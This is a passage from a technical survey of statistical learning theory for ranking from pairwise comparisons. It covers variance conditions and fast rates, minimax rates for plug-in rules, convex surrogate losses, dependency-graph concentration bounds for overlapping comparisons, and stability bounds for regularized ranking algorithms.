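a form that Vayatis (2014), in *Applications of Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Scoring and Ranking Problems*, gives in an overview of this work. The constant C is universal but large. Clémençon and colleagues believe that the constants in their proof are far from the best possible, and they offer no guess at better ones. The rate is what the argument needs, since a remainder of order V/n cannot spoil any rate up to 1/n.

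The second main result follows. Under the variance condition, for a class of VC dimension V, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f̂) − R* ≤ 2(min R(f) − R*) + C(V ln(n/δ)/n)^(1/(2−α)).

This bounds the excess risk over the best possible rule, whether or not that rule is in the class. The constant C now also depends on c.

| α | Exponent 1/(2 − α) | Rate in n, apart from logarithms | Increase in items that cuts the last term tenfold |
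|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | n^(−2/3) | 32 times |
| 1 | 1 | n^(−1) | 10 times |

For α = 0 the condition always holds, and the rate is no better than in the first theorem. A larger α improves the bound only if the class contains a rule close to the optimum. The approximation error min R(f) − R* is multiplied by 2, compared with 1 in the first theorem, so the second bound is worse when this error dominates. The proof allows any factor greater than 1 in place of 2, but a smaller factor requires a larger C.

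### When the variance condition holds

In the bipartite problem, the condition follows from an assumption on η. Suppose that for every x

E|η(x) − η(X′)|^(−α) ≤ c.

No value of η may then have too many other items close to it. Write M for the event that f orders X and X′ against η. Since q_f is zero on every other pair,

Var h_f ≤ E[P(M | X)²].

For each X, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds P(M | X)² by the product of E[1_M · |η(X) − η(X′)|^α | X] and E[|η(X) − η(X′)|^(−α) | X]. The second factor is at most c by assumption, and the expectation of the first factor is at most Λ(f)^α by Jensen's inequality.

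The assumption is mild for any α < 1. If η(X) has a density that never exceeds B, it holds with c = 2B/(1 − α). The excess risk then shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, provided the class contains an optimal rule. Although c grows without limit as α approaches 1, choosing 1 − α = 1/ln n adds only one more logarithmic factor to the bound. The assumption is much more restrictive at α = 1, where it fails, for instance, if X is uniform on an interval and η is differentiable. For smaller α, it can fail if many items share exactly the same value of η.

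Using all pairs has an advantage here, as an example shows. Let η(X) be uniform between 0 and 1, and divide this range into ten equal bands. The rule f sorts items correctly between bands but reverses the order within each band. It misorders one pair in ten, but only pairs with similar η, so its excess risk is just 0.0033. We can then ask how reliably 1,000 training items show that f is worse than the optimal rule.

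| Training pairs | Excess risk of f | Standard error of its estimate | Chance that f looks better than the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 disjoint pairs | 0.0033 | 0.0082 | about a third |
| All 499,500 pairs | 0.0033 | 0.0015 | about 1% |

The difference arises because each item has partners on both sides within its band. When we average over all these partners, the pairs that f ranks wrongly and those it ranks correctly by luck largely cancel. The variance of q_f on a single pair is 0.033, but the variance of h_f is only 0.0006. If we halve the width of the bands, the excess risk and the variance of h_f both fall to a quarter, but the variance of q_f only halves. For rules of this kind, the condition therefore holds with α = 1 for all pairs, but only with α = ½ for disjoint pairs.

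Clémençon and colleagues make the same comparison in general terms. To apply their reasoning to the variance of q_f, as a learner with disjoint pairs would have to, they need |η(x) − η(x′)| to stay above a positive constant for all x ≠ x′, which is possible only if η(X) is discrete. This somewhat overstates the disadvantage of disjoint pairs. If η(X) has a density of at most B, the probability that f misorders a pair is at most 2Bt + Λ(f)/t for every t > 0. The first term covers pairs whose η values differ by less than t, and the second covers the rest. The best choice of t gives 2√(2BΛ(f)), which is the variance condition with α = ½. Disjoint pairs therefore achieve a rate of n^(−2/3), and using all pairs improves this to nearly n^(−1).

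The comparison is less favorable to all pairs in regression. If Y = m(X) without noise, sorting by m is perfect, so R* is zero and the variance of h_f is at most R(f). The condition then holds with α = 1, and the last term of the bound is of order V ln(n/δ)/n. But disjoint pairs reach the same rate, because the variance of q_f is also at most R(f). With Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation may vary with X, the condition depends on the difference between m(X) and m(X′) relative to the noise in Y − Y′. It holds for every α < 1 if m(X) has a bounded density and the noise level is bounded. The same is true of other symmetric noise whose density falls off on both sides of zero.

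### How fast ranking can be learned

These results are upper bounds, and they give the fastest rates only if the class contains an optimal rule. Clémençon and Robbiano (2011), in *Minimax Learning Rates for Bipartite Ranking and Plug-in Rules*, replaced this requirement with the assumption that η is a smooth function of d features. They sought the minimax rate, the best rate any method can guarantee for all distributions of a given type. Their method estimates η from the data and sorts items by the estimate.

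Their noise condition is that for every x and every t between 0 and 1

P(|η(X) − η(x)| ≤ t) ≤ Ct^α.

This condition is almost equivalent to the earlier assumption on η. The earlier assumption implies this condition with the same α, and this condition implies the earlier assumption for every smaller α.

Suppose the estimate of η is never off by more than e. Sorting by it can only misorder two items whose η differs by at most 2e. Such pairs make up at most a share C(2e)^α of the total, and each adds at most 2e to the excess risk, which is therefore at most C(2e)^(1+α). For a function η with β derivatives, and under a condition on the density of the features, the best estimates have a maximum error of order (ln n/n)^(β/(2β+d)). The excess risk is then of order

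(ln n/n)^((1+α)β/(2β+d)).

A more careful analysis removes the logarithm. The resulting rate is faster than n^(−1/2) if 2αβ exceeds d, the number of features. With α = 1 and β = 2, the rate is n^(−2/3) for two features but only n^(−1/6) for twenty. The earlier theorem's nearly 1/n rate relies on a much stronger assumption than smoothness, namely that a class of finite VC dimension contains an optimal rule.

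Clémençon and Robbiano also explain why ranking cannot match the fastest rates in classification. A classifier only has to find the boundary where η = ½. If few items lie near it, α can be arbitrarily large, and rates faster than 1/n become possible. To rank well, a model has to get every level of η right, and η(X) cannot stay away from all the values it takes. That limits α to at most 1 and keeps the rate slower than 1/n. The paper proves a matching lower bound in one specific situation, so it only partly settled whether these rates are optimal. The method requires a bandwidth for estimating η, and the best choice depends on β, which is usually unknown. In *Upper bounds and aggregation in bipartite ranking*, Robbiano (2013) weighted several estimates of η by their empirical ranking risk and showed that the combination adapts to both α and β.

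### Losses that an algorithm can minimize

The results so far are about a learner that exactly minimizes the 0–1 ranking loss. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* that this problem is NP-hard even for linear functions. In practice, algorithms minimize a convex loss such as the exponential loss in RankBoost, the hinge loss in support vector machines or the logistic loss in reward models.

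Clémençon and colleagues extended only their first theorem to convex losses. Averaging over orderings works for any pairwise loss, so the bound on the excess convex risk again uses the Rademacher complexity on ⌊n/2⌋ disjoint pairs, multiplied by a factor that grows with the range of the scores. A small excess convex risk implies a small excess ranking risk. For the hinge loss, the two are of the same order. For the exponential and logistic losses, the ranking guarantee is only of the order of the square root of the excess convex risk, so an excess convex risk of 0.01 gives a ranking bound of order 0.1.

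Extending the variance argument to this setting in full generality took longer. In *Pairwise Ranking with Gaussian Kernels*, Lei and Shi (2023) applied it to a common form of regularized ranking. The learner minimizes the average loss over all pairs plus a penalty λ‖f‖² on the norm of f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions whose smoothness depends on the kernel. The value f(x, x′) is positive if x should rank higher than x′, and swapping the two items reverses its sign. The proof splits the error with the Hoeffding decomposition, as in the 2008 work, and requires a variance condition only on the loss averaged over a random partner.

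Their rates depend on how hard the data are to rank and how complex the inputs are. The exponent γ comes from the condition that the probabilities of y > y′ and y < y′ differ by at most t for at most a fraction Ct^γ of all pairs. The inputs have d features but may lie on a set of lower dimension D, such as a curved surface. For the hinge loss, another exponent, b, is large when few pairs, or only very noisy ones, lie near the boundary where the best prediction changes sign. For the square loss, s is the smoothness of the best predictor.

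| Method | Loss | Exponent of 1/n, apart from logarithms | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | Hinge | b(γ + 1) / (b(γ + 2) + 2D(γ + 1)) | Ranking |
| Gaussian kernel | Square | (γ + 1)s / ((γ + 2)(s + D)) | Ranking |
| Deep ReLU network | Square | 2s/(2s + d) | Squared error |

With the hinge loss, γ = 1 and b = 2, the exponent is 0.4 for inputs on a curve (D = 1) and 0.09 for inputs that fill ten dimensions. Lei and Shi conclude that a low intrinsic dimension can overcome the curse of dimensionality, in which learning rates worsen as the number of features grows. But the hinge-loss bound includes a factor (ln n)^(2d+1), which depends on the number of features d, not on D. With ten features on a curve, this factor alone outweighs n^(−0.4) until n reaches about 10^130, so the result describes the limit of very large samples and has no direct use for data sets of realistic size.

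The benefit of using all pairs also depends on the noise condition. In the bipartite problem, a bounded density for η(X) gives γ = 1, and the hinge-loss exponent then stays below 2/3 however large b is, while disjoint pairs achieved 2/3 above. Lei and Shi note that the stronger noise conditions of Clémençon and colleagues would give a better variance bound.

The network result in the last row comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose general theorem covers losses that change at a bounded rate with the prediction. The theorem measures a class of functions by its covering numbers, which count how many functions are needed to approximate every member to a given accuracy. Previous work required the class to be convex or to have a finite VC dimension, but this theorem requires neither. A set of neural networks is usually not convex, and many kernel spaces have infinite VC dimension. For classes comparable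 to those of VC dimension V, the rate is again (V ln n/n)^(1/(2−α)), up to the approximation error.

This generality has a price, because the variance condition now applies to the whole pair loss:

E[q_f²] ≤ c(E q_f)^α.

For ranking with a bounded density of η(X), this version gives α = ½ instead of nearly 1, so the theorem does not show the advantage of using all pairs that the 2008 result established for this case. The choice of version makes no difference for the square loss. When the task is to predict the difference y − y′ between two bounded labels, the expectation of q_f is the mean squared distance between f and the best predictor, and q_f² is at most a constant times the squared distance on each pair. The condition therefore holds with α = 1 for any distribution.

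For this task, Zhou and colleagues use ReLU networks, which are built from the function max(0, t). They run one network on (x, x′) and on (x′, x), limit both outputs to a fixed range, and subtract the second from the first, so that swapping the items reverses the sign of the prediction. The best predictor is m(x) − m(x′), where m(x) is the expected label of item x. If m has s bounded derivatives, the excess risk is of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to logarithmic factors. This matches the best possible rate for ordinary regression from n independent examples. The network takes 2d inputs, but the rate depends only on d because the best predictor is a difference of two functions of d variables.

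### Dependence on the size of the class

All these bounds depend on the capacity of the class, measured by VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or covering numbers. For linear scoring with d features, V = d, and the bounds are informative only if there are many more items than features. In metric learning, the usual generalized distance on d features has d(d + 1)/2 free parameters, or 5,050 for 100 features. Zhou and colleagues obtain a rate of 1/√n with a constant that grows with the number of parameters. Since the bound divides capacity by the number of items, a thousand items with 100 features are far too few for an informative guarantee, however many pairs they form.

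These bounds are even less useful for large neural networks. In the ReLU theorem, the number of nonzero weights is about n^(d/(2s+d)), which is roughly a thousand for ten features (d = 10), s = 5 and a million items. In these bounds, a network's capacity grows at least in proportion to its number of weights, so they give no useful guarantee for a network with more weights than items. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the empirical risk, which no practical algorithm can guarantee for a deep network.

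Computation is a separate obstacle. A million items form about 500 billion pairs, so later work studies learners that sample a subset. Bounds based on algorithmic stability depend on how much the learned model changes when one training item changes, rather than on the capacity of the model class, so they can apply to classes of unlimited capacity.

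## Dependency graphs for arbitrary sets of comparisons, 2004–2024

Few data sets contain every pair. A company that pays people to compare a thousand documents might buy judgments on only 5,000 of the 499,500 pairs. Hoeffding's average over orderings requires every pair to appear equally often, so it doesn't apply when most pairs are missing. *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables* (Janson, 2002) extended Hoeffding's method to any set of comparisons. The paper appeared in a journal in 2004, and in 2005 other researchers used the extended method to bound the risk of learned models.

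### Splitting the comparisons into disjoint sets

Any set of comparisons defines two graphs. In the comparison graph, the vertices are items and each comparison is an edge between two of them. In the dependency graph, the vertices are the comparisons, and an edge joins any two that share an item. The survey *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) notes that the dependency graph is the line graph of the comparison graph. Comparisons with no edges between them in the dependency graph share no items, so their losses are independent.

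This independence depends on assumptions about the data. In *Learning from Networked Examples*, Wang, Guo and Ramon (2014) assume that the items are drawn independently, that each label depends only on the two items in its pair and its own noise, and that the choice of comparisons does not depend on the items' features. These conditions can fail if, for example, a company buys extra judgments on documents that earlier judges disagreed about.

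Janson's method requires a fractional cover of the dependency graph. The cover consists of sets C_j of comparisons, with no item shared within a set, and a weight w_j between 0 and 1 for each set. For every comparison, the weights of the sets that contain it must add up to 1. The fractional chromatic number χ is the smallest possible total weight. If every weight is 1, the cover is an ordinary coloring in which each set is one color.

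A fractional coloring can have a total weight smaller than the number of colors an ordinary coloring needs. For example, comparing five items in a ring gives the pairs 12, 23, 34, 45 and 51. No three of these pairs are disjoint, so an ordinary coloring needs three colors. There are five sets of two disjoint pairs, and each pair belongs to two of these sets. Giving every set a weight of ½ therefore gives each pair a weight of 1, and the total weight of the sets is 2.5.

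For a fixed model f and a loss between 0 and 1, Janson's inequality is

P(R̂(f) − R(f) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2(N/χ)t²).

It is Hoeffding's inequality with N/χ in place of N, so N/χ is the effective sample size according to the bound.

In the proof, let S_j be the sum of ℓ − R(f) over the pairs in C_j. Since each comparison has a total weight of 1,

R̂(f) − R(f) = (1/N) · Σ w_j S_j.

For any positive numbers p_j that add up to 1, Jensen's inequality gives

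exp(λ(R̂(f) − R(f))) ≤ Σ p_j exp(λw_j S_j/(N p_j)).

Each S_j is a sum of |C_j| independent variables, so the expectation of the j-th exponential is at most exp(λ²w_j²|C_j|/(8N²p_j²)). Choosing p_j proportional to w_j√|C_j| makes all these exponents equal, and Markov's inequality with the best λ then gives a bound of exp(−2N²t²/T²), where T = Σ w_j√|C_j|. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives T² ≤ (Σ w_j) · (Σ w_j|C_j|) = χN.

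The last step loses nothing when the sets are equal in size, as they are for all pairs, but it can loosen the bound considerably when they are not. Suppose that among 1,000 comparisons only two share an item. Then χ = 2 and N/χ = 500. A cover with one set of 999 comparisons and another of one has T² ≈ 1,063, so the bound before the last step has an effective sample size of 941. Janson notes that this earlier form can be much better, but the later work described here mostly uses the simpler N/χ.

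Janson also gives a version that takes the variance ζ₂ of the loss on a single pair into account:

P(R̂(f) − R(f) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−8(N/χ)t² / (25(ζ₂ + t/3))).

For small t, this is the tighter of the two whenever ζ₂ is below 0.16.

### Three comparison graphs

If all comparisons are disjoint, a single set covers them, so χ = 1 and N/χ = N.

When the comparisons are all pairs of n items and n is even, a round-robin tournament schedule provides a cover. The schedule has n − 1 rounds of n/2 games, and each round is a set of disjoint pairs, so χ is at most n − 1. χ can't be smaller, because each item appears in n − 1 comparisons and no two of them can be in the same set. Hence N/χ = n/2, which agrees with Hoeffding's bound.

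At the other extreme, one item appears in every comparison. No two comparisons are then disjoint, so each needs its own set, and N/χ = 1 regardless of N.

In general, a coloring of the dependency graph is an edge coloring of the comparison graph. If D is the largest number of comparisons that any item has, then χ is at least D, because those D comparisons all need different colors. By Vizing's theorem, D + 1 colors suffice if no pair occurs twice, so χ then lies between D and D + 1. If several people judge the same pair, χ can be as large as 3D/2, by an older theorem of Shannon's. Counting how often the most common item appears therefore gives an estimate of χ.

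| Comparisons among 1,000 items | N | χ | N/χ | 5% threshold for a fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint pairs | 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.055 |
| Ten comparisons for each item | 5,000 | 10 to 11 | 455 to 500 | 0.055 to 0.057 |
| All pairs | 499,500 | 999 | 500 | 0.055 |
| One item with all the others | 999 | 999 | 1 | none below 1 |

The effective sample size, N/χ, is at most n/2 because n items can form at most n/2 disjoint pairs. The limit is lower when some items appear in more comparisons than others. If items have d̄ comparisons on average and at most D, then N = nd̄/2, and N/χ is at most (n/2) · (d̄/D). For example, if one document appears in 200 of 5,000 comparisons among 1,000 documents, N/χ is at most 25, however evenly the other comparisons are spread.

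### When one item is in every comparison

An effective sample size of 1 for 999 comparisons that all share one document is pessimistic, but largely justified if the aim is to estimate the ordinary population risk. A model that badly overrates the shared document but ranks the others perfectly would get almost every training pair wrong, yet would rarely misorder a fresh pair. The variance of the average loss is ζ₁ + (ζ₂ − ζ₁)/N, which approaches ζ₁ instead of zero as N grows. With the earlier values ζ₁ = 0.03 and ζ₂ = 0.20, the standard error stays above 0.17 no matter how many comparisons there are.

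Conditioning on the shared item z gives a much tighter bound, but only for comparisons that involve z. With z fixed, only the other items and the label noise are random, and these are independent across comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality then holds with N = 999, and the 5% threshold is 0.039. The standard proof for a learned model also works, because we can replace each of the other items with an independent copy without affecting any other comparison.

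This argument bounds q₁(z), the expected loss on a fresh comparison with the same document z. That is enough if every future comparison will involve z, for instance because z is a fixed reference that new documents have to outscore, but not for ranking the new documents among themselves. If z is less relevant than every other document, a model can give z the lowest score and all the others the same higher score. Such a model orders every training pair correctly but has learned nothing about the order of the other documents.

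### Bounds for a learned model

Janson's inequality covers one model at a time. In 2005, Usunier, Amini and Gallinari, in *Generalization error bounds for classifiers trained with interdependent data*, extended it to whole classes. They first generalized McDiarmid's inequality to functions that split into a weighted sum with one term for each set of the cover. They then defined the fractional Rademacher complexity,

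Rad\*(F) = (1/N) · Σ w_j E max |Σ σₖ f(Wₖ)|,

where the outer sum runs over the sets of the cover, the inner sum over the comparisons Wₖ in C_j, and the maximum over all f in F. (The paper omits the absolute value and includes an extra factor of 2.) If F is the class of losses, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2 Rad\* + √(χ ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

The swap that failed for overlapping pairs works again within each set, because no two comparisons in a set share an item. Exchanging the pair 12 for its ghost therefore changes no other bracket in that set's sum. To treat the sets separately, the proof takes the worst model for each one, as Clémençon and colleagues do for each ordering.

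The complexity also depends on N/χ. If the Rademacher complexity on k independent examples is at most M/√k for every k, then Rad\* is at most M√(χ/N). A bound for independent classification data therefore also applies to comparisons when N is replaced by N/χ. For linear scoring functions, M is BΓ, where B is the largest allowed norm of the weight vector and Γ is the largest norm of the difference between two items' features.

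The two-model class that violated the naive inequality consists of the useless ranking model and its reverse. For this class, 2 Rad\* is about 0.071 with all pairs of a thousand items. The true expected gap is 0.0084, so the bound holds but is over eight times as large as the gap.

In bipartite ranking, the comparisons are all the positive–negative pairs. If there are more negative than positive items, we can match each positive item with a different negative one, then shift all the partners by one place, and repeat. After n₋ rounds, every pair has occurred exactly once. Hence χ is the size of the larger class, and N/χ is the size of the smaller one, n_min. For a fixed model and 1,000 documents, the resulting bound reduces the two-sided 95% margin of Agarwal and colleagues from 0.086 to 0.061 if 500 documents are relevant, but only from 0.143 to 0.136 if 100 are.

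Usunier and colleagues also give a bound for linear scoring functions that one can compute from the training data. The probability of misordering a random positive–negative pair is at most

average margin loss + 2BΓ/√n_min + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n_min)).

The margin loss is 0 if the positive item scores at least 1 higher than the negative one, 1 if it scores no higher, and linear in between. For 1,000 positives, at least as many negatives and δ = 5%, the last term is 0.13. With only 50 positives it is 0.58, which leaves hardly any guarantee.

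Zhang and Amini apply the same framework to classification with K classes. Each of n examples contributes K − 1 comparisons between its correct class and the others. These overlap with each other but not with those from other examples, so χ = K − 1 and N/χ = n. Comparisons grouped by prompt have a similar structure.

### Randomized models and small variances

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the capacity of a class with a measure of how far training moves a probability distribution over models. Before seeing the data, the learner fixes a distribution P, called the prior. After training, the learner chooses another distribution Q and draws a model from it at random for each prediction. Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2010), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

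kl(ê, e) ≤ (χ/N) · [KL(Q, P) + ln((N/χ + 1)/δ)].

Here ê and e are the average empirical and population errors of models drawn from Q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much Q differs from P, and kl is the same divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities ê and e. The proof applies the usual exponential bound to each set of the cover and combines the results with Jensen's inequality, as Janson's proof does.

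For all pairs of 1,000 items, with a divergence of 10 and δ = 5%, a training error of 10% gives a bound of about 20% on the population error. Treating all 499,500 pairs as independent would incorrectly give 10.3%. At zero training error, the valid bound is 3.8%, because the inequality is much tighter near zero. For linear scoring, P can be a standard normal distribution over weight vectors and Q the same distribution shifted by a distance μ. The divergence is then μ²/2 regardless of the number of features, so the bound doesn't depend on dimension as VC bounds do. The guarantee applies to models drawn at random from Q, and the error of a majority vote over Q is at most twice their average error.

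Ralaivola and colleagues note that their result applies even when the learner knows only the order within some of the pairs and no item's own label. They also found that dropping data can tighten the bound. In the earlier example with a single overlap among 1,000 comparisons, omitting one of the two overlapping comparisons raises N/χ from 500 to 999. The learner must choose which comparisons to omit before computing the bound, or add a term to the bracket that covers every possible choice. For one omission out of 1,000, that term is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

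*Entropy-Based Concentration Inequalities for Dependent Variables* (Ralaivola and Amini, 2015) gave bounds that use the variance of the loss. It combined fractional covers with the entropy method, a standard way to prove sharp inequalities for maxima over a class. For bipartite ranking with fewer positives than negatives, the bound covers only models whose loss on a pair has variance at most r. The deviation term is then (5/4)√(2r ln(1/δ)/n₊) plus a term of order ln(1/δ)/n₊. With 1,000 positives, r = 0.01 and δ = 5%, the two can add up to 0.016, compared with 0.039 without the variance, although this choice of constants doubles the complexity term.

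Ralaivola and Amini present the result as a starting point for faster rates, but r limits the variance of the loss on a single pair, not the smaller variance that remains after averaging over an item's partners. So the inequality alone is not enough to derive the advantage that Clémençon and colleagues proved for using all pairs instead of disjoint pairs.

### Weighting the comparisons

N/χ can drop when one adds data, which is a defect of the method. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a data set in which some comparisons have no items in common with any other and the rest all share one item. With 100 disjoint comparisons and ten that share an item, χ = 10 and N/χ = 11, although the 100 disjoint comparisons alone would give 100. Adding an eleventh comparison with the shared item lowers N/χ to 10.1.

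Their remedy is to weight the comparisons themselves. Give each comparison k a weight vₖ ≥ 0 such that the weights at every item add up to at most 1, and let s be the total weight. For a fixed model, the weighted average loss then satisfies Hoeffding's inequality with s in place of N:

P((1/s) · Σ vₖℓₖ − R(f) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2st²).

A generalization of Hölder's inequality gives one proof. Under the condition on the weights, E exp(λ Σ vₖℓₖ) is at most the product of the terms (E exp(λℓₖ))^vₖ, and the rest of Hoeffding's proof still works. In the example, each of the 100 disjoint comparisons gets a weight of 1 and each of the ten others gets 0.1, so s = 101. Adding a comparison can't lower the best possible s, since the new comparison can have a weight of zero.

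*Learning from networked examples in a k-partite graph* (2013) explains that the best weights can be found by solving a linear program, which standard software does efficiently, and that the resulting s is at least the size of the largest set of disjoint examples. Finding that set is computationally hard in general when examples combine three or more items, but not when they are pairs.

Equal weights of 1/D are always allowed and give s = N/D, so the unweighted average satisfies the inequality with D in place of χ. The gain is small for pairs, because χ is at most D + 1 when no pair repeats. In the ring of five items, the effective sample size rises from 2 to 2.5. The gain can be much larger when each example combines many items, such as a project with several team members. Suppose any two of N projects share a member, but nobody works on more than two of them. Then N/χ = 1, while N/D = N/2.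 The dependency graph is the same as if one person worked on every project, so a method that uses only this graph gives the same bound in both cases.

### Why the bounds are worst-case

A dependency graph shows which comparisons may be dependent but not how strongly. Janson warns that his method can be wasteful when the dependencies are weak, because it uses only the independence within suitable sets. For example, if each of 1,000 documents appears in ten comparisons, every comparison overlaps with 18 others, and the variance of the average is (ζ₂ + 18ζ₁)/5,000, where ζ₂ is the variance of one comparison and ζ₁ is the covariance of two that share a document. With ζ₁ = 0.03 and ζ₂ = 0.20, this equals the variance of an average of 1,351 independent comparisons, while Janson's effective sample size, N/χ, is at most 500.

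In the worst case, when every pair's loss is a sum of two item contributions, the average loss over the 5,000 comparisons has exactly the same variance as the average over 500 independent ones. Improving the bound therefore requires information about the losses as well as the graph.

Weighting doesn't solve this problem. For all pairs of 1,000 items, the best total weight is 500 whether we spread it evenly or put it all on 500 disjoint pairs, although the even spread has less than a third of the variance in the example. In the data set with ten comparisons that share an item, those ten count as one independent comparison under the weighting, but as 4.3 by variance with the same ζ₁ and ζ₂.

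Comparisons that share an item can still be independent. An example is the earlier metric learning model, which predicts different labels for every pair, when two labels are equally common. If one item appears in all N comparisons, the N errors are independent because each has probability ½ whatever the shared item's label is, but the graph of shared items still gives N/χ = 1.

Joining only those comparisons whose losses are pairwise dependent can produce an invalid bound. For the same model, the errors on the pairs 12, 13 and 23 are independent two at a time but not jointly, so such a graph would have no edges, which would wrongly imply that all three are jointly independent. Janson gives an equivalent example with products of random signs. The formal definition in the paper by Ralaivola and colleagues has this flaw, but their ranking bounds are sound because the graphs behind them join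 all pairs that share an item.

In their survey, Zhang and Amini discuss mixing coefficients, which measure the strength of dependence, as an alternative to dependency graphs. These coefficients are usually hard to estimate, whereas it is easy to check whether two comparisons share an item. For future work, they suggest weighted dependency graphs and combining dependency graphs with mixing coefficients.

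The survey also includes a bound based on algorithmic stability, in which β is the largest change in the loss when the learner leaves out one comparison. For a loss between 0 and 1, its deviation term is

(4β + 1/N) · √(Λ ln(1/δ)/2),

where Λ is small if the dependency graph is close to a forest, a graph without cycles. For independent comparisons Λ = N, and the term shrinks if β is of order 1/N. For all pairs from n items, any two comparisons that don't overlap have a neighbor in common. The graph is then so far from a forest that Λ is of order N², and the deviation term does not shrink as n grows. Agarwal and Niyogi's work on ranking avoids this difficulty by changing one item at a time, together with all its comparisons.

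## Stability of regularized ranking algorithms, 2005–2009

Capacity-based bounds limit the gap between population and empirical risk for every model in a class, although training returns only one of them. For learning from single examples, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, instead asked how much the learned model changes when one training example changes. If it never changes much, its generalization gap is small, however large the class. The idea goes back to Rogers and Wagner, who in 1978 studied nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label a new example by a vote among the closest training examples. VC bounds give no guarantee for these classifiers because their class has infinite VC dimension, but each training example affects only the predictions near it.

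Two groups extended stability analysis to ranking. Agarwal and Niyogi covered items with binary labels in *Stability and Generalization of Bipartite Ranking Algorithms* (2005) and items with real-valued labels in a 2009 paper. In *Magnitude-Preserving Ranking Algorithms* (2007), Cortes, Mohri and Rastogi studied models that predict how much better one item is than another.

### From a stable model to a small gap

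Let f be the model that an algorithm learns from n items, and fⁱ the model it learns after a new item takes the place of the i-th. The algorithm has uniform loss stability β if

|ℓ(f; z, z′) − ℓ(fⁱ; z, z′)| ≤ β

for every training set, every replacement and every test pair z, z′. It has uniform score stability ν if, in the same worst case, no item's score changes by more than ν. Both quantities depend on n and should shrink as n grows.

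Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and B and that the order of the training items makes no difference to the algorithm. Agarwal and Niyogi prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

R(f) < R̂(f) + 2β + (nβ + B)√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

The proof applies McDiarmid's inequality to the gap R(f) − R̂(f), as a function of the n independent items. When one item changes, the loss on every fixed pair changes by at most β, and so does the population risk. The empirical risk changes for two reasons. Training pairs without the item contribute at most β, because only the model has changed. On pairs with the item, the loss can change by as much as B, but these are only a share 2/n of all pairs, so they contribute at most 2B/n. Altogether the gap changes by at most 2(β + B/n), and McDiarmid's inequality gives

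P(gap − E gap ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt²/(2(nβ + B)²)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ produces the last term of the bound.

It remains to show that the expected gap is at most 2β. By symmetry, every training pair has the same expected loss, so E R̂(f) = E ℓ(f; Z₁, Z₂). Swapping Z₁ and Z₂ with two ghost items Z′₁ and Z′₂, both in the training set and in the pair on which we measure the loss, leaves the joint distribution unchanged. E R̂(f) is therefore also the expected loss on the ghost pair of a model trained with Z′₁ and Z′₂ in place of Z₁ and Z₂. The expected population risk E R(f) is the expected loss on the same ghost pair of the model trained on the original items. The two training sets differ in two items, so the models' losses differ by at most 2β.

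The stability proof exchanges whole items, which avoids the problem with the standard proof, which had to exchange pairs one at a time. It also needs no random signs. Agarwal and Niyogi remark that readers may be surprised that the argument for classification works for ranking almost unchanged. Bousquet and Elisseeff had used McDiarmid's inequality to account for how the model changes in response to a new example. The inequality applies to any function of independent variables, so it also accounts for the overlap between pairs.

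For an algorithm that ignores its data, β is 0, and with B = 1 the bound reduces to McDiarmid's inequality for a fixed model, whose 5% threshold is 0.077 for a thousand items. For any other algorithm, the bound has an extra term of √n · β, up to constants, so it is useful only if β shrinks faster than 1/√n. In the 2005 version for two labels, n₊n₋/n replaces n, as in the AUC bound of Agarwal and colleagues.

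### A margin loss in place of the 0–1 loss

No useful algorithm is stable under the 0–1 ranking loss. Suppose replacing one training item reverses the model's order for just one pair of items, which need not be in the training set. If the labels make the original order correct, the loss on that pair rises from 0 to 1, so β = 1. An algorithm can avoid this only by ordering all items the same way whatever the training data.

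Agarwal and Niyogi therefore measure stability with a loss that falls gradually. In their setting, the labels lie between 0 and M, and misordering two items costs |y − y′|. Let d be the score of the item with the larger label minus the score of the other. For a constant γ > 0, their loss is

- |y − y′| if d ≤ 0;
- |y − y′| − d/γ if d is between 0 and γ|y − y′|;
- 0 if d is larger still.

This loss is never below the actual ranking penalty, so any upper bound on its expectation is also an upper bound on the ranking risk. It changes by at most 1/γ for each unit of change in d. Since d depends on two scores, an algorithm with score stability ν has loss stability 2ν/γ, and the theorem becomes

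R(f) < R̂_γ(f) + 4ν/γ + (2nν/γ + M)√(2 ln(1/δ)/n),

where R is the ranking risk and R̂_γ is the average of the new loss over the training pairs. With labels 0 and 1 and γ = 1, it matches the margin loss of Usunier and colleagues on positive–negative pairs.

A larger γ makes the stability terms smaller but raises the training loss on pairs with similar scores. The bound requires choosing γ before seeing the data. For classification, Bousquet and Elisseeff also proved a version that holds for every γ in a range simultaneously, but its stability terms are larger by a factor of e and it has an extra term that grows very slowly as γ approaches zero.

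### Why regularization makes ranking stable

The main example is a learner that minimizes R̂(f) + λ‖f‖², the kind of penalized risk that Lei and Shi later studied. Here f is a scoring function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space with kernel k(x, x′). The proof needs two constants. The first, κ, satisfies k(x, x) ≤ κ² for every x, which implies |f(x)| ≤ κ‖f‖. Two functions that are close in norm therefore give every item similar scores. For the Gaussian kernel, κ = 1. The second constant, σ, limits how fast the training loss responds to the scores:

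|ℓ(f; z, z′) − ℓ(g; z, z′)| ≤ σ(|f(x) − g(x)| + |f(x′) − g(x′)|).

If the loss is also convex in f, the learner has score stability

ν = 8σκ²/(λn).

To see why, let f be the minimizer for the original items, g the minimizer after a replacement, and h = (f + g)/2 the function halfway between them. Write R̂ⁱ for the empirical risk after the replacement. On its own data, neither f nor g can have a higher penalized risk than h. Adding these two inequalities gives

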